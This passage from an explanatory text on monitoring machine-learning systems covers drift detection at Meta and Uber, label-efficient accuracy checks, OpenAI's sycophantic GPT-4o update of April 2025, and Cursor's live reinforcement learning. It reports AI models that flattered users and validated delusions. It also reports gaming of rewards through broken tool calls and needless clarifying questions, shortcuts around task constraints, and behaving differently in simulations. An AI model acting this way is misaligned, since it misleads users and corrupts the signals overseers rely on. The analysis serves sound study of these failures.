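The KS test did much better. At every batch size, it raised false alarms on an average of less than 0.5 days out of 30, and it detected up to 90% of the days on which Singh had shifted people's ages. MMD also gave few false alarms but missed almost all the shifts. The study used one dataset and changed one feature, so its ranking of the measures may not hold for other datasets or features.

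That result did not hold at Meta, where Shankar and colleagues found that the KS test produced a large number of false alarms. The two results are compatible because Singh's largest batch had 500 records, while Meta's can run to several petabytes, and at that size almost any difference is statistically significant. Meta's datasets also have tens of thousands of features. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 20,000 unchanged features every day would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day.

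Stricter limits reduce false alarms but also miss more real changes. Too many false alarms lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop reading alerts. Meta's engineers originally received an alert whenever the share of examples containing a feature fell by more than 30%. They got so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts. Some engineers spent months adjusting the limits, which helped, but they eventually abandoned the method.

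### One alert for a group of features

Meta's replacement, GATE, produces fewer alerts by treating related features as a group. For example, a dataset may record separately whether a viewer watched for one, two and five seconds, and all three tend to move together.

Each day, the software summarises every feature with six statistics, including its average, the share of examples that contain it and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day. It then expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its recent average. If a feature is normally present in 98% of examples, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a fall to 95% puts it six standard deviations below normal. GATE averages the sizes of these deviations within each group, finds the most similar earlier days that had no known fault, and raises an alarm if even those days differ greatly from today. This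 allows for regular patterns, because a quiet Sunday can resemble earlier Sundays even if it differs greatly from Saturday.

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two months of Instagram data, split into two datasets of about 30 days and at least 20,000 features each. They set each method's alarm threshold so that it caught 90% of the days that led to a fall in the model's performance, then measured what share of its alarms were correct. GATE's share was 2.9 times that of an earlier published method on one dataset and 1.3 times on the other, an average of 2.1 times.

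The improvement on the first dataset is less certain than it sounds because only about five of its days (17%) counted as failures under the strictest definition. One more or one fewer false alarm would change the result noticeably. GATE also needs at least a week of data before its alerts are very informative.

GATE did help in one case where engineers had spent several days trying to find out why a model's performance had dropped. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most of them had at least one unusual statistic. The group that GATE ranked as most unusual contained many audio features, which led the engineers to a bug in the sound.

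### Blocking a batch or only raising an alert

An operator who finds a suspicious batch of data can block it, which keeps any model trained on it out of production, or send an alert and let training continue. Shankar and colleagues describe a tradeoff between blocking too often, which leaves a stale model in service, and blocking too rarely, which lets broken models through.

Whether to block flagged batches depends heavily on how common faults are. Suppose 2% of batches are bad, and a check catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of good batches. Out of 1,000 batches, it flags 18 bad ones and 49 good ones. If the operator blocks them all, nearly three-quarters of the blocked batches are good. That may be acceptable for a model that loses little by missing a day, but not for one that has to keep up with the news.

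When faults are very frequent, a check can also block much of the training. In Meta's second dataset, between 44% and 59% of the days led to a drop in performance, depending on how the researchers defined a drop, so even a perfect check would have blocked about half of all training.

Automatic blocking therefore makes sense only when a check is rarely wrong and the fault is serious, such as an empty batch or a required feature of the wrong type. An alert is better for a moderate shift in one feature's distribution. With a staging buffer, the operator can compromise by training a candidate model on the suspicious batch and having someone review both the batch and the model before promotion.

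### Checking accuracy when the inputs look normal

All these checks examine a model's input data, but a change in that data is an unreliable guide to the model's accuracy. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) write in *MLDEMON* that such a change is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a change in accuracy. A feature can shift without doing harm if the model hardly uses it. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same. In 2020, for example, people typed the same searches for Wuhan as before but wanted different results, and no statistic computed from the searches alone could have revealed that change.

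Checking whether a model is still accurate requires correct labels, which often have to come from paid experts. One simple policy is to have experts label a few examples at regular intervals. Another, Request-and-Reverify, is to request labels only when a drift detector raises an alarm. This uses fewer labels when the detector is good, but it misses any drop in accuracy that doesn't set off the detector.

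MLDemon, the method that Ginart and colleagues propose, combines the two:

1. A drift detector gives the latest data a score for how unusual it is.
2. The software ranks that score against all earlier scores.
3. The higher the rank, the more often the software asks an expert for a label. The rate never falls below a minimum, even if the data looks entirely normal, and never exceeds what the operator can afford.
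4. The software estimates the model's accuracy from the most recent labels.

If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above a certain level, the software can also use fewer labels when its estimate is far from that level. For example, a model that must exceed 80% accuracy needs fewer labels when its estimated accuracy is 95% than when it is 81%.

The minimum rate makes it possible to guarantee the quality of the estimate, provided that the data changes gradually. If *Δ* is the most that the data can change from one request to the next and *ε* is the average error the operator will tolerate, the share of requests that need labels in the worst case grows in proportion to

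*Δ* × log(1 / *ε*) / *ε*³

Halving the tolerated error therefore takes more than eight times as many labels, and doubling the rate at which the data changes takes twice as many. Ginart and colleagues proved that no policy can do substantially better in the worst case, and that Request-and-Reverify has no useful guarantee with any detector.

They compared the three policies on eight streams of data, including an email inbox from the early 2000s, Australian weather records and photographs of faces in which more and more people wore masks. They measured error in three ways, which gave 24 comparisons of how well each policy balanced error against the number of labels it used. MLDemon did best in 19 comparisons and was never more than 18% worse than the best policy. Request-and-Reverify was at least 90% worse than the best in seven. When labels were scarce, MLDemon's estimates of accuracy had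 about 20% less error than Request-and-Reverify's for the same number of labels.

Those estimates were still rough because each used only the latest 15 labels. For a model that is right 80% of the time, such an estimate is typically off by about ten percentage points. The researchers also assumed that experts answer immediately and are always right, and that the model itself stays fixed. An operator who retrains every night would have to run each new model on the recent labelled examples to estimate its accuracy. Even so, people who poison the training data can't easily reach the experts who regularly supply labels.

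### What large operators do now

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, one of the fullest recent accounts of these checks in use, describes the safeguards that the company added in the first half of 2025. Uber's central platform supports more than 400 machine-learning applications, runs over 20,000 training jobs a month and makes more than 15 million predictions a second at peak times.

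Before training, the platform checks incoming data against a schema and looks for shifts in its distribution. Engineers must mark missing values as missing instead of substituting a constant such as −1. Each training run records the normal range of every numeric feature for later comparison. Before promoting a new model, engineers test it on past data, and over 75% of the most important live applications also use shadow running. The platform then releases the model gradually.

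Once a model is live, the platform tracks missing values, drift, differences between training and serving data, and the distribution of the model's predictions. Engineers can compare these by region, which helps them see small groups that an overall average would hide. The platform can send alerts automatically, and in high-risk cases it can block promotion until someone resolves the problem. Uber says engineers now discover faults within hours that used to last for days.

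Uber lists narrower conditions for automatic rollback. High error rates, slow responses and excessive processor use can trigger it, and all of these measure the health of the service. A model that has learned something wrong could run without triggering a rollback, so someone would have to notice an alert about its data or predictions and act on it. Uber also scores its teams on how many models have tests and monitoring, which measures how widely teams have adopted the safeguards but not how well they work. The company gives no false-alarm rate.

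Few organisations publish such evidence. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of those included no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live use. The review also found that detecting problems is now mostly automated, while people still do much of the work of setting limits, finding causes and deciding what to do.

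Limits are harder to set for newer models. Many of Uber's models now receive embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or an image. No single number in the list has a meaning that engineers could base a rule on, and Uber says statistical drift checks are no longer enough for these models. It wants tools that detect changes in what the inputs mean, but does not yet describe any.

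## The GPT-4o update that learned from thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Fortune described a screenshot in which ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI later said the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ordinary users gave in good faith. Nobody had attacked the system, for example by using ratings to teach it false facts.

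### How OpenAI built the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of the update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one candidate model and reviewed it.

Training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Engineers first fine-tune it on good responses written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such questions as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

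*R* = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + …

Here each *r* is one signal's score and each *w* is the weight that engineers give it.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what that signal measured.

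### Why changes can pass separately and fail together

Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user. The primary signal scores the honest answer 3 points higher, but user ratings score the flattering answer 4 points higher. A second new signal, which rewards the use of remembered details, scores the flattering answer 2 points higher because that answer says more about the user. These figures are invented to show how the failure can happen.

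| Weights in training | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 3.0 |
| 70% primary, 30% user ratings | 0.9 |
| 70% primary, 30% memory | 1.5 |
| 40% primary, 30% user ratings, 30% memory | −0.6 |

Training favours the honest answer only while it scores higher overall than the flattering one. Each new signal reduces the lead that the primary signal gives the honest answer, but neither reverses it alone, so engineers who tested the signals separately would find that the model still answered honestly. A test that records only which answer the model gives won't show how much of that lead is left.

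The cause is also hard to find afterwards. In this example, removing either new signal would stop the flattery, so either could look like the only cause. With ten changes there are 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to train and compare. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update as an incident whose cause was not obvious even to the developer.

Only testing the combined model can catch this kind of failure before release. OpenAI did test it, using four kinds of review.

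### Why each check let the update through

OpenAI tested the candidate offline on fixed sets of test cases for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. But none of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

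Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees that the company should have had such a test, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* he also asks what it would have shown. The answer depends on how the test defines sycophancy. A test that only counted how often the model agreed with users would penalise it for agreeing with people who were right.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to release a model. These checks were poorly suited to catching a chatbot that praises bad plans, because it harms people who have asked for nothing forbidden.

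The third check was an A/B test with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers first narrowed many candidates to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

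OpenAI judged A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The tests therefore measured approval, which the update had also been trained to increase. As with a spam filter tested on the poisoned labels it learned from, the score could rise while the answers got worse. The tests can't show whether approval rose because the answers were more useful or because they were more flattering. Adding more testers would measure approval more precisely but wouldn't remove the bias. Choosing the most popular of several candidates could make the problem worse, because it selects for flattery a second time.

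The length of the test may have mattered too. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery, but not if they go on enjoying it for months.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some testers said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says that no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

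Hill and Valentino-DeVries give an account less favourable to OpenAI. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that HH had seemed off. They report that it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal test results did not include this discussion, but OpenAI's account would then understate what its staff knew.

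OpenAI trusted good metrics over its testers' unease when it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, arguing that expert testers should have a veto. He says that if they collectively object, the company should at least find out why before releasing the model.

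Giving testers a veto would sometimes delay harmless changes, since they may simply dislike a new style. But their judgement was the only one of the four checks that caught the problem, and it did not depend on whether users approved. Investigating a vague objection is also a small burden compared with the harm of releasing a bad model to everyone. Staff could have investigated by comparing a sample of HH's answers to personal questions with the previous version's.

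### Five days in April

OpenAI released the update to everyone within two days but took longer to withdraw it.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored usage and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
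| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Engineers can change it without retraining the model, so changing it was the quickest remedy. But nothing outside the model enforces the system prompt, so it is not an output limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), changes to system prompts affect responses less than changes to training do.

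OpenAI said the rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, and this was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not return to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A checkpoint stores everything the model has learned, so rolling back cannot remove one unwanted behavior and keep the improvements that came with it.

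Warning signs appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three people who died. These reports can't establish how much any particular version contributed.

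### Were the ratings to blame?

OpenAI published no measurements with its explanation, but reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries supports it. They write that staff who examined HH's training found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

It is less clear how new this use of ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected ratings for years, had apparently never trained on them in this way before. But in its first statement, the company described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models, and did not say that this was new. OpenAI may have used them differently in earlier updates, or given them less weight.

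Some critics think thumbs-up ratings should not be used as a reward at all. In his post, Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. He also quotes Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, who argues that a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems can cheat but does little harm by it, whereas a model rewarded by user metrics will learn to manipulate people. Such manipulation is a form of reward hacking, which Cursor's makers also encountered when they trained coding models on users' behaviour.

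Later research partly supports the critics. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot responses. An automated grader scored how far each response agreed with the user. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

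| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

On average, people only weakly preferred agreement, and the preference was often strongest when the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference was much stronger when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Of the three, Chatbot Arena is the closest to ChatGPT's ratings because its votes come from people using chatbots. Ratings like these could teach a model to flatter the people who most need to hear an objection.

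The same study adds some evidence about memory. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case against blaming ratings in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

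This is good evidence that sycophancy often begins before preference training. It is weaker evidence about why GPT-4o suddenly became more sycophantic with the April update, because the model was already sycophantic before then. Yang and colleagues also tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that did not learn from live thumbs ratings. But each of OpenAI's updates includes new fine-tuning on example responses as well as reinforcement learning, so those examples could have contributed too.

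### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, explain their known limitations and, in some cases, let volunteers test a model before release.

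The clearest evidence that OpenAI acted is the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025. On a fixed set of prompts likely to provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in a random sample of responses. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. The April A/B test had not included a measure like this, which does not depend on whether the user liked the response.

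However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader, or a similar one, scored the tests, they would miss the same kinds of sycophancy as the training, just as users' liking for flattery affected both the training and the test in April. The card doesn't explain how the training grader and the test grader were related. Some outside evidence is consistent with OpenAI's figures. Researchers at Stanford and MIT found that GPT-5 handled conversations about mental health better than GPT-4o, although this is not the same as measuring sycophancy.

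OpenAI's later tests concentrate on the most serious cases. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026) cover ChatGPT's default models from May and August 2026. Their safety sections report results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but no sycophancy score. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz objects that such measures only test whether the model violated a policy. A model that praises a bad business plan might not violate any policy.

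One of the models in the August release did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that online experiments had found no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would keep monitoring. This decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025 because the online experiments measured the harm itself instead of user approval. But a small online test can miss the rare conversations that the simulations were designed to imitate. OpenAI disclosed the poor result, as it had promised to do with known limitations.

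The promise to block releases is harder to verify because system cards describe models that OpenAI decided to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that can block even internal use, but the company introduced them mainly because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They therefore provide little evidence of whether a tester's unease over tone would now stop a release.

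OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, and Mowshowitz criticised the omission. GPT-5 also launched with a router that chooses which model answers each request, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include users' preferences and how often they switch models. Using preferences this way is more limited than using them to reward the chatbot's own words, because the router can only choose among models that have already been reviewed.

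Reducing sycophancy displeased many users, who complained that GPT-5 lacked the personality they had grown attached to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that Altman responded by bringing GPT-4o back for paying users. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

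### A habit that spread from one reward

OpenAI later traced a less harmful fault to a single reward signal. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Staff measured this because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher had asked them to include the word in a check of verbal tics. They did not find the increase especially alarming at the time.

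The habit grew, and staff investigated again after GPT-5.4. "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Engineers then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

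Although engineers applied this reward only when the model used the Nerdy personality, the habit spread to other responses. As mentions of creatures increased in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in the rest. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop can reinforce such habits. The model produces more of the rewarded style, engineers reuse some of its outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the next model learns the habit from them. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, as well as an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

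Counting words is a simple form of distribution monitoring, but someone has to know which words to count or investigate many harmless changes in vocabulary. Sycophancy would be harder to detect this way because it has no characteristic word.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI again relied on a written instruction for Codex, its coding tool, this time telling the model not to mention goblins.

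## Cursor's coding models, retrained on user behaviour within hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, has released new versions of its own models several times a day, whereas OpenAI released a major update to GPT-4o every few months. Cursor trains each version on what programmers did with the previous one. The models learn mainly from behaviour, such as whether someone accepts a suggestion, keeps the code or sends a complaint. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The product became Grok Build on 30 November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, but its engineers described their training methods under the name Cursor.

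### What a suggestion is worth

Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. In 2025 the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor plenty of data on which suggestions people accepted. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and the next edit is sometimes impossible to predict, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

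GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that the filter scored each situation with a small model that had 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

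Cursor built the decision into Tab's training instead. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so it is worth showing. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Engineers can set any other threshold *t* by rewarding acceptance with 1 − *t* and rejection with −*t*.

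Under this simplified reward, adding a closing bracket earns as much as writing a correct ten-line function. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

A reward gives a weaker guarantee than a filter. Copilot's filter would block a low-scoring suggestion no matter how the main model had changed. Tab's threshold depends on what the model has learned, so misleading data could shift it.

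The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before with fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would accept about 38% of them, which is again about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. These figures are weak evidence of whether the accepted code was good, because the training rewarded acceptance.

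### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model chooses partly at random among possible actions. If *π*(*a*) is the probability that the model gives to action *a* in some situation, each recorded action pushes the parameters by an amount proportional to

reward × gradient of log *π*(*a*)

Averaged over the model's own actions, these pushes point in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

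This works only if the actions came from the model being trained. Engineers call such data on-policy. After an update, the existing data describes how people responded to a different model. Engineers can reweight old data, but this becomes unreliable when the two models behave very differently. If the old model chose some suggestion 1% of the time and the new one chooses it 50% of the time, each old example of it has to count fifty times, so a few users can determine the result.

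Cursor has to release a new model to find out how people respond to it. In 2025 the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. It searches a codebase, edits files and runs commands, sometimes over dozens of steps. Cursor trains it first in simulated sessions, where it can attempt the same task many times and a failure wastes only computing time. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it.

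Cursor therefore continues the training on live use, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning. This can't replace the simulated training, because people would not use a bad model for long enough to teach it anything. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the cycle in March 2026:

1. People work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from their sessions.
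2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust the model's weights and produces a candidate.
4. Cursor runs the candidate through its evaluation suites.
5. If there is no significant regression, Cursor releases the candidate to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release nearly five versions a day.

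The fourth step is the candidate's staging buffer. Its main reference set is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from real sessions by Cursor's own engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), the median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and comes with much shorter instructions. Cursor also tests ambiguous requests, interruptions and questions that call for no edit, but has not said which of these tests a live candidate must pass.

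A reference set is useful only if the model hasn't trained on the answers. The technical report said that drawing tasks from internal sessions avoided this problem completely. Four months later, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an old snapshot of the company's codebase had accidentally entered the training data of a larger model, giving that model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the snapshot from the training data for future models.

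### Fresh data or a long wait

Suppose Cursor held every candidate for 24 hours so that people could examine it. If training paused during the hold, each cycle would take 29 hours instead of five, and the model would get about 25 updates a month instead of 144. If training continued, it would have to use sessions from the old version, and by the end of the hold those sessions would be almost five updates out of date. Jackson and colleagues warn that stale data makes learning harder and increases the risk that training will exaggerate a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

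In simulated training, Cursor accepts data from a version of the model that is a few training steps old, because waiting would leave expensive processors idle. It limits the gap by sending new weights to the simulations often, even in the middle of a session. Live training is stricter about old data, and Cassano said its processors stand idle for long periods as a result.

A company could also release the candidate to 5% of its users and train on their sessions, while everyone else stayed on a version reviewers had approved. The data would be fresh, and few people would use an unreviewed model. But the live signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of sessions, which 5% of users would take 20 times as long to supply.

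Longer tasks may ease the conflict. In March 2026, users typically responded within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours, so users will give feedback less often, but on finished work. Cassano said the team was shortening its retraining cycle at the time but would eventually have to lengthen it for this reason. A few hours of review would then add proportionately less to each cycle.

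### What the A/B tests measured

Cursor reports these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. If they are relative changes, and 10% of users had previously sent a dissatisfied follow-up, the new figure would be about 9.7%. A drop of that size could still matter over millions of sessions, but Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders can't judge how much of it was due to chance.

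In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor measures quality when it tests changes to the software around its models. Cursor tracks what fraction of the code an agent changed is still in place after fixed intervals. It also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they are satisfied. Moving on to the next feature is a strong sign that the agent did its job, while pasting in an error message is a sign that it didn't.

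If Composer's live reward uses similar signals, its A/B tests share the reward's bias, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-4o. Cursor has disclosed only part of that reward. Cassano said the live signals show whether a user was "happy or sad" about a response, but would not discuss the reward used in Composer 2's simulated training.

### Broken tool calls

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in the right format. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

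Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken tool call is dropped from the data and so in effect scores 0. Training makes real attempts at such tasks less likely but never penalises broken calls, so broken calls become a larger share of the model's responses. Tab also gets 0 for doing nothing, but its engineers wanted it to hold back when it was likely to be wrong.

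Discarding malformed records is ordinary data cleaning. It usually does little harm when a faulty sensor produced them, but in this case the model's own behaviour determined which records were kept. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

Cursor has not disclosed which control caught the problem. Its monitoring of live errors could have. Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when a known type of error, such as an invalid argument, far exceeds its usual rate for that tool and model, but they do not connect these alerts with the incident.

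### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and a bad edit could lower that reward. Composer learned to avoid this loss by asking for clarification when an edit was risky.

Cursor wanted the agent to ask such questions when a request was ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which the engineers do not explain, the reward never discouraged asking, however often the agent did it. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen "precipitously" if they had not changed the reward.

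Cursor caught this failure through distribution monitoring. It was tracking how often Composer edited code, saw the rate fall and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. It published a chart of the editing rate but not the details of the new reward.

Measures of service health would probably have looked normal, since a question is a valid and quick reply. Pre-release tests can also miss a gradual decline, as with boiling frog poisoning. If each release cut the editing rate by 1%, the rate would fall by 28% in a week of nearly five releases a day. A model with this fault might even have scored better on one of Cursor's own tests, which checks that the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that rarely edits anything would do well on that test.

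### Do users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more to exploit, including every flaw in how Cursor collects data and converts it into rewards. But they argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain there than in simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it. Live users need working code and complain when they don't get it, which helps Cursor find the flaw the model was exploiting.

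The argument is sound for faults that users notice and that affect the reward. If Composer says it has fixed a bug and the program still crashes, the user will probably object within minutes. The argument is weaker as a general claim because it holds only "if our reward truly captures what users want", and in both disclosed failures the reward did not. Users who received a broken call or a needless question got less help, but the reward did not reflect this. Cursor has said how it found only one of these faults, which was through its engineers' own monitoring.

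Engineers can also detect cheating in simulation better than the argument implies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild features that an agent had deleted from a codebase. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both workarounds with monitoring software that uses AI agents.

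During Composer 2's simulated training, the engineers had also noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal tool. They sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Live users provide a check that simulations lack, but monitoring is useful in both settings.

### Harm that appears after the first hour

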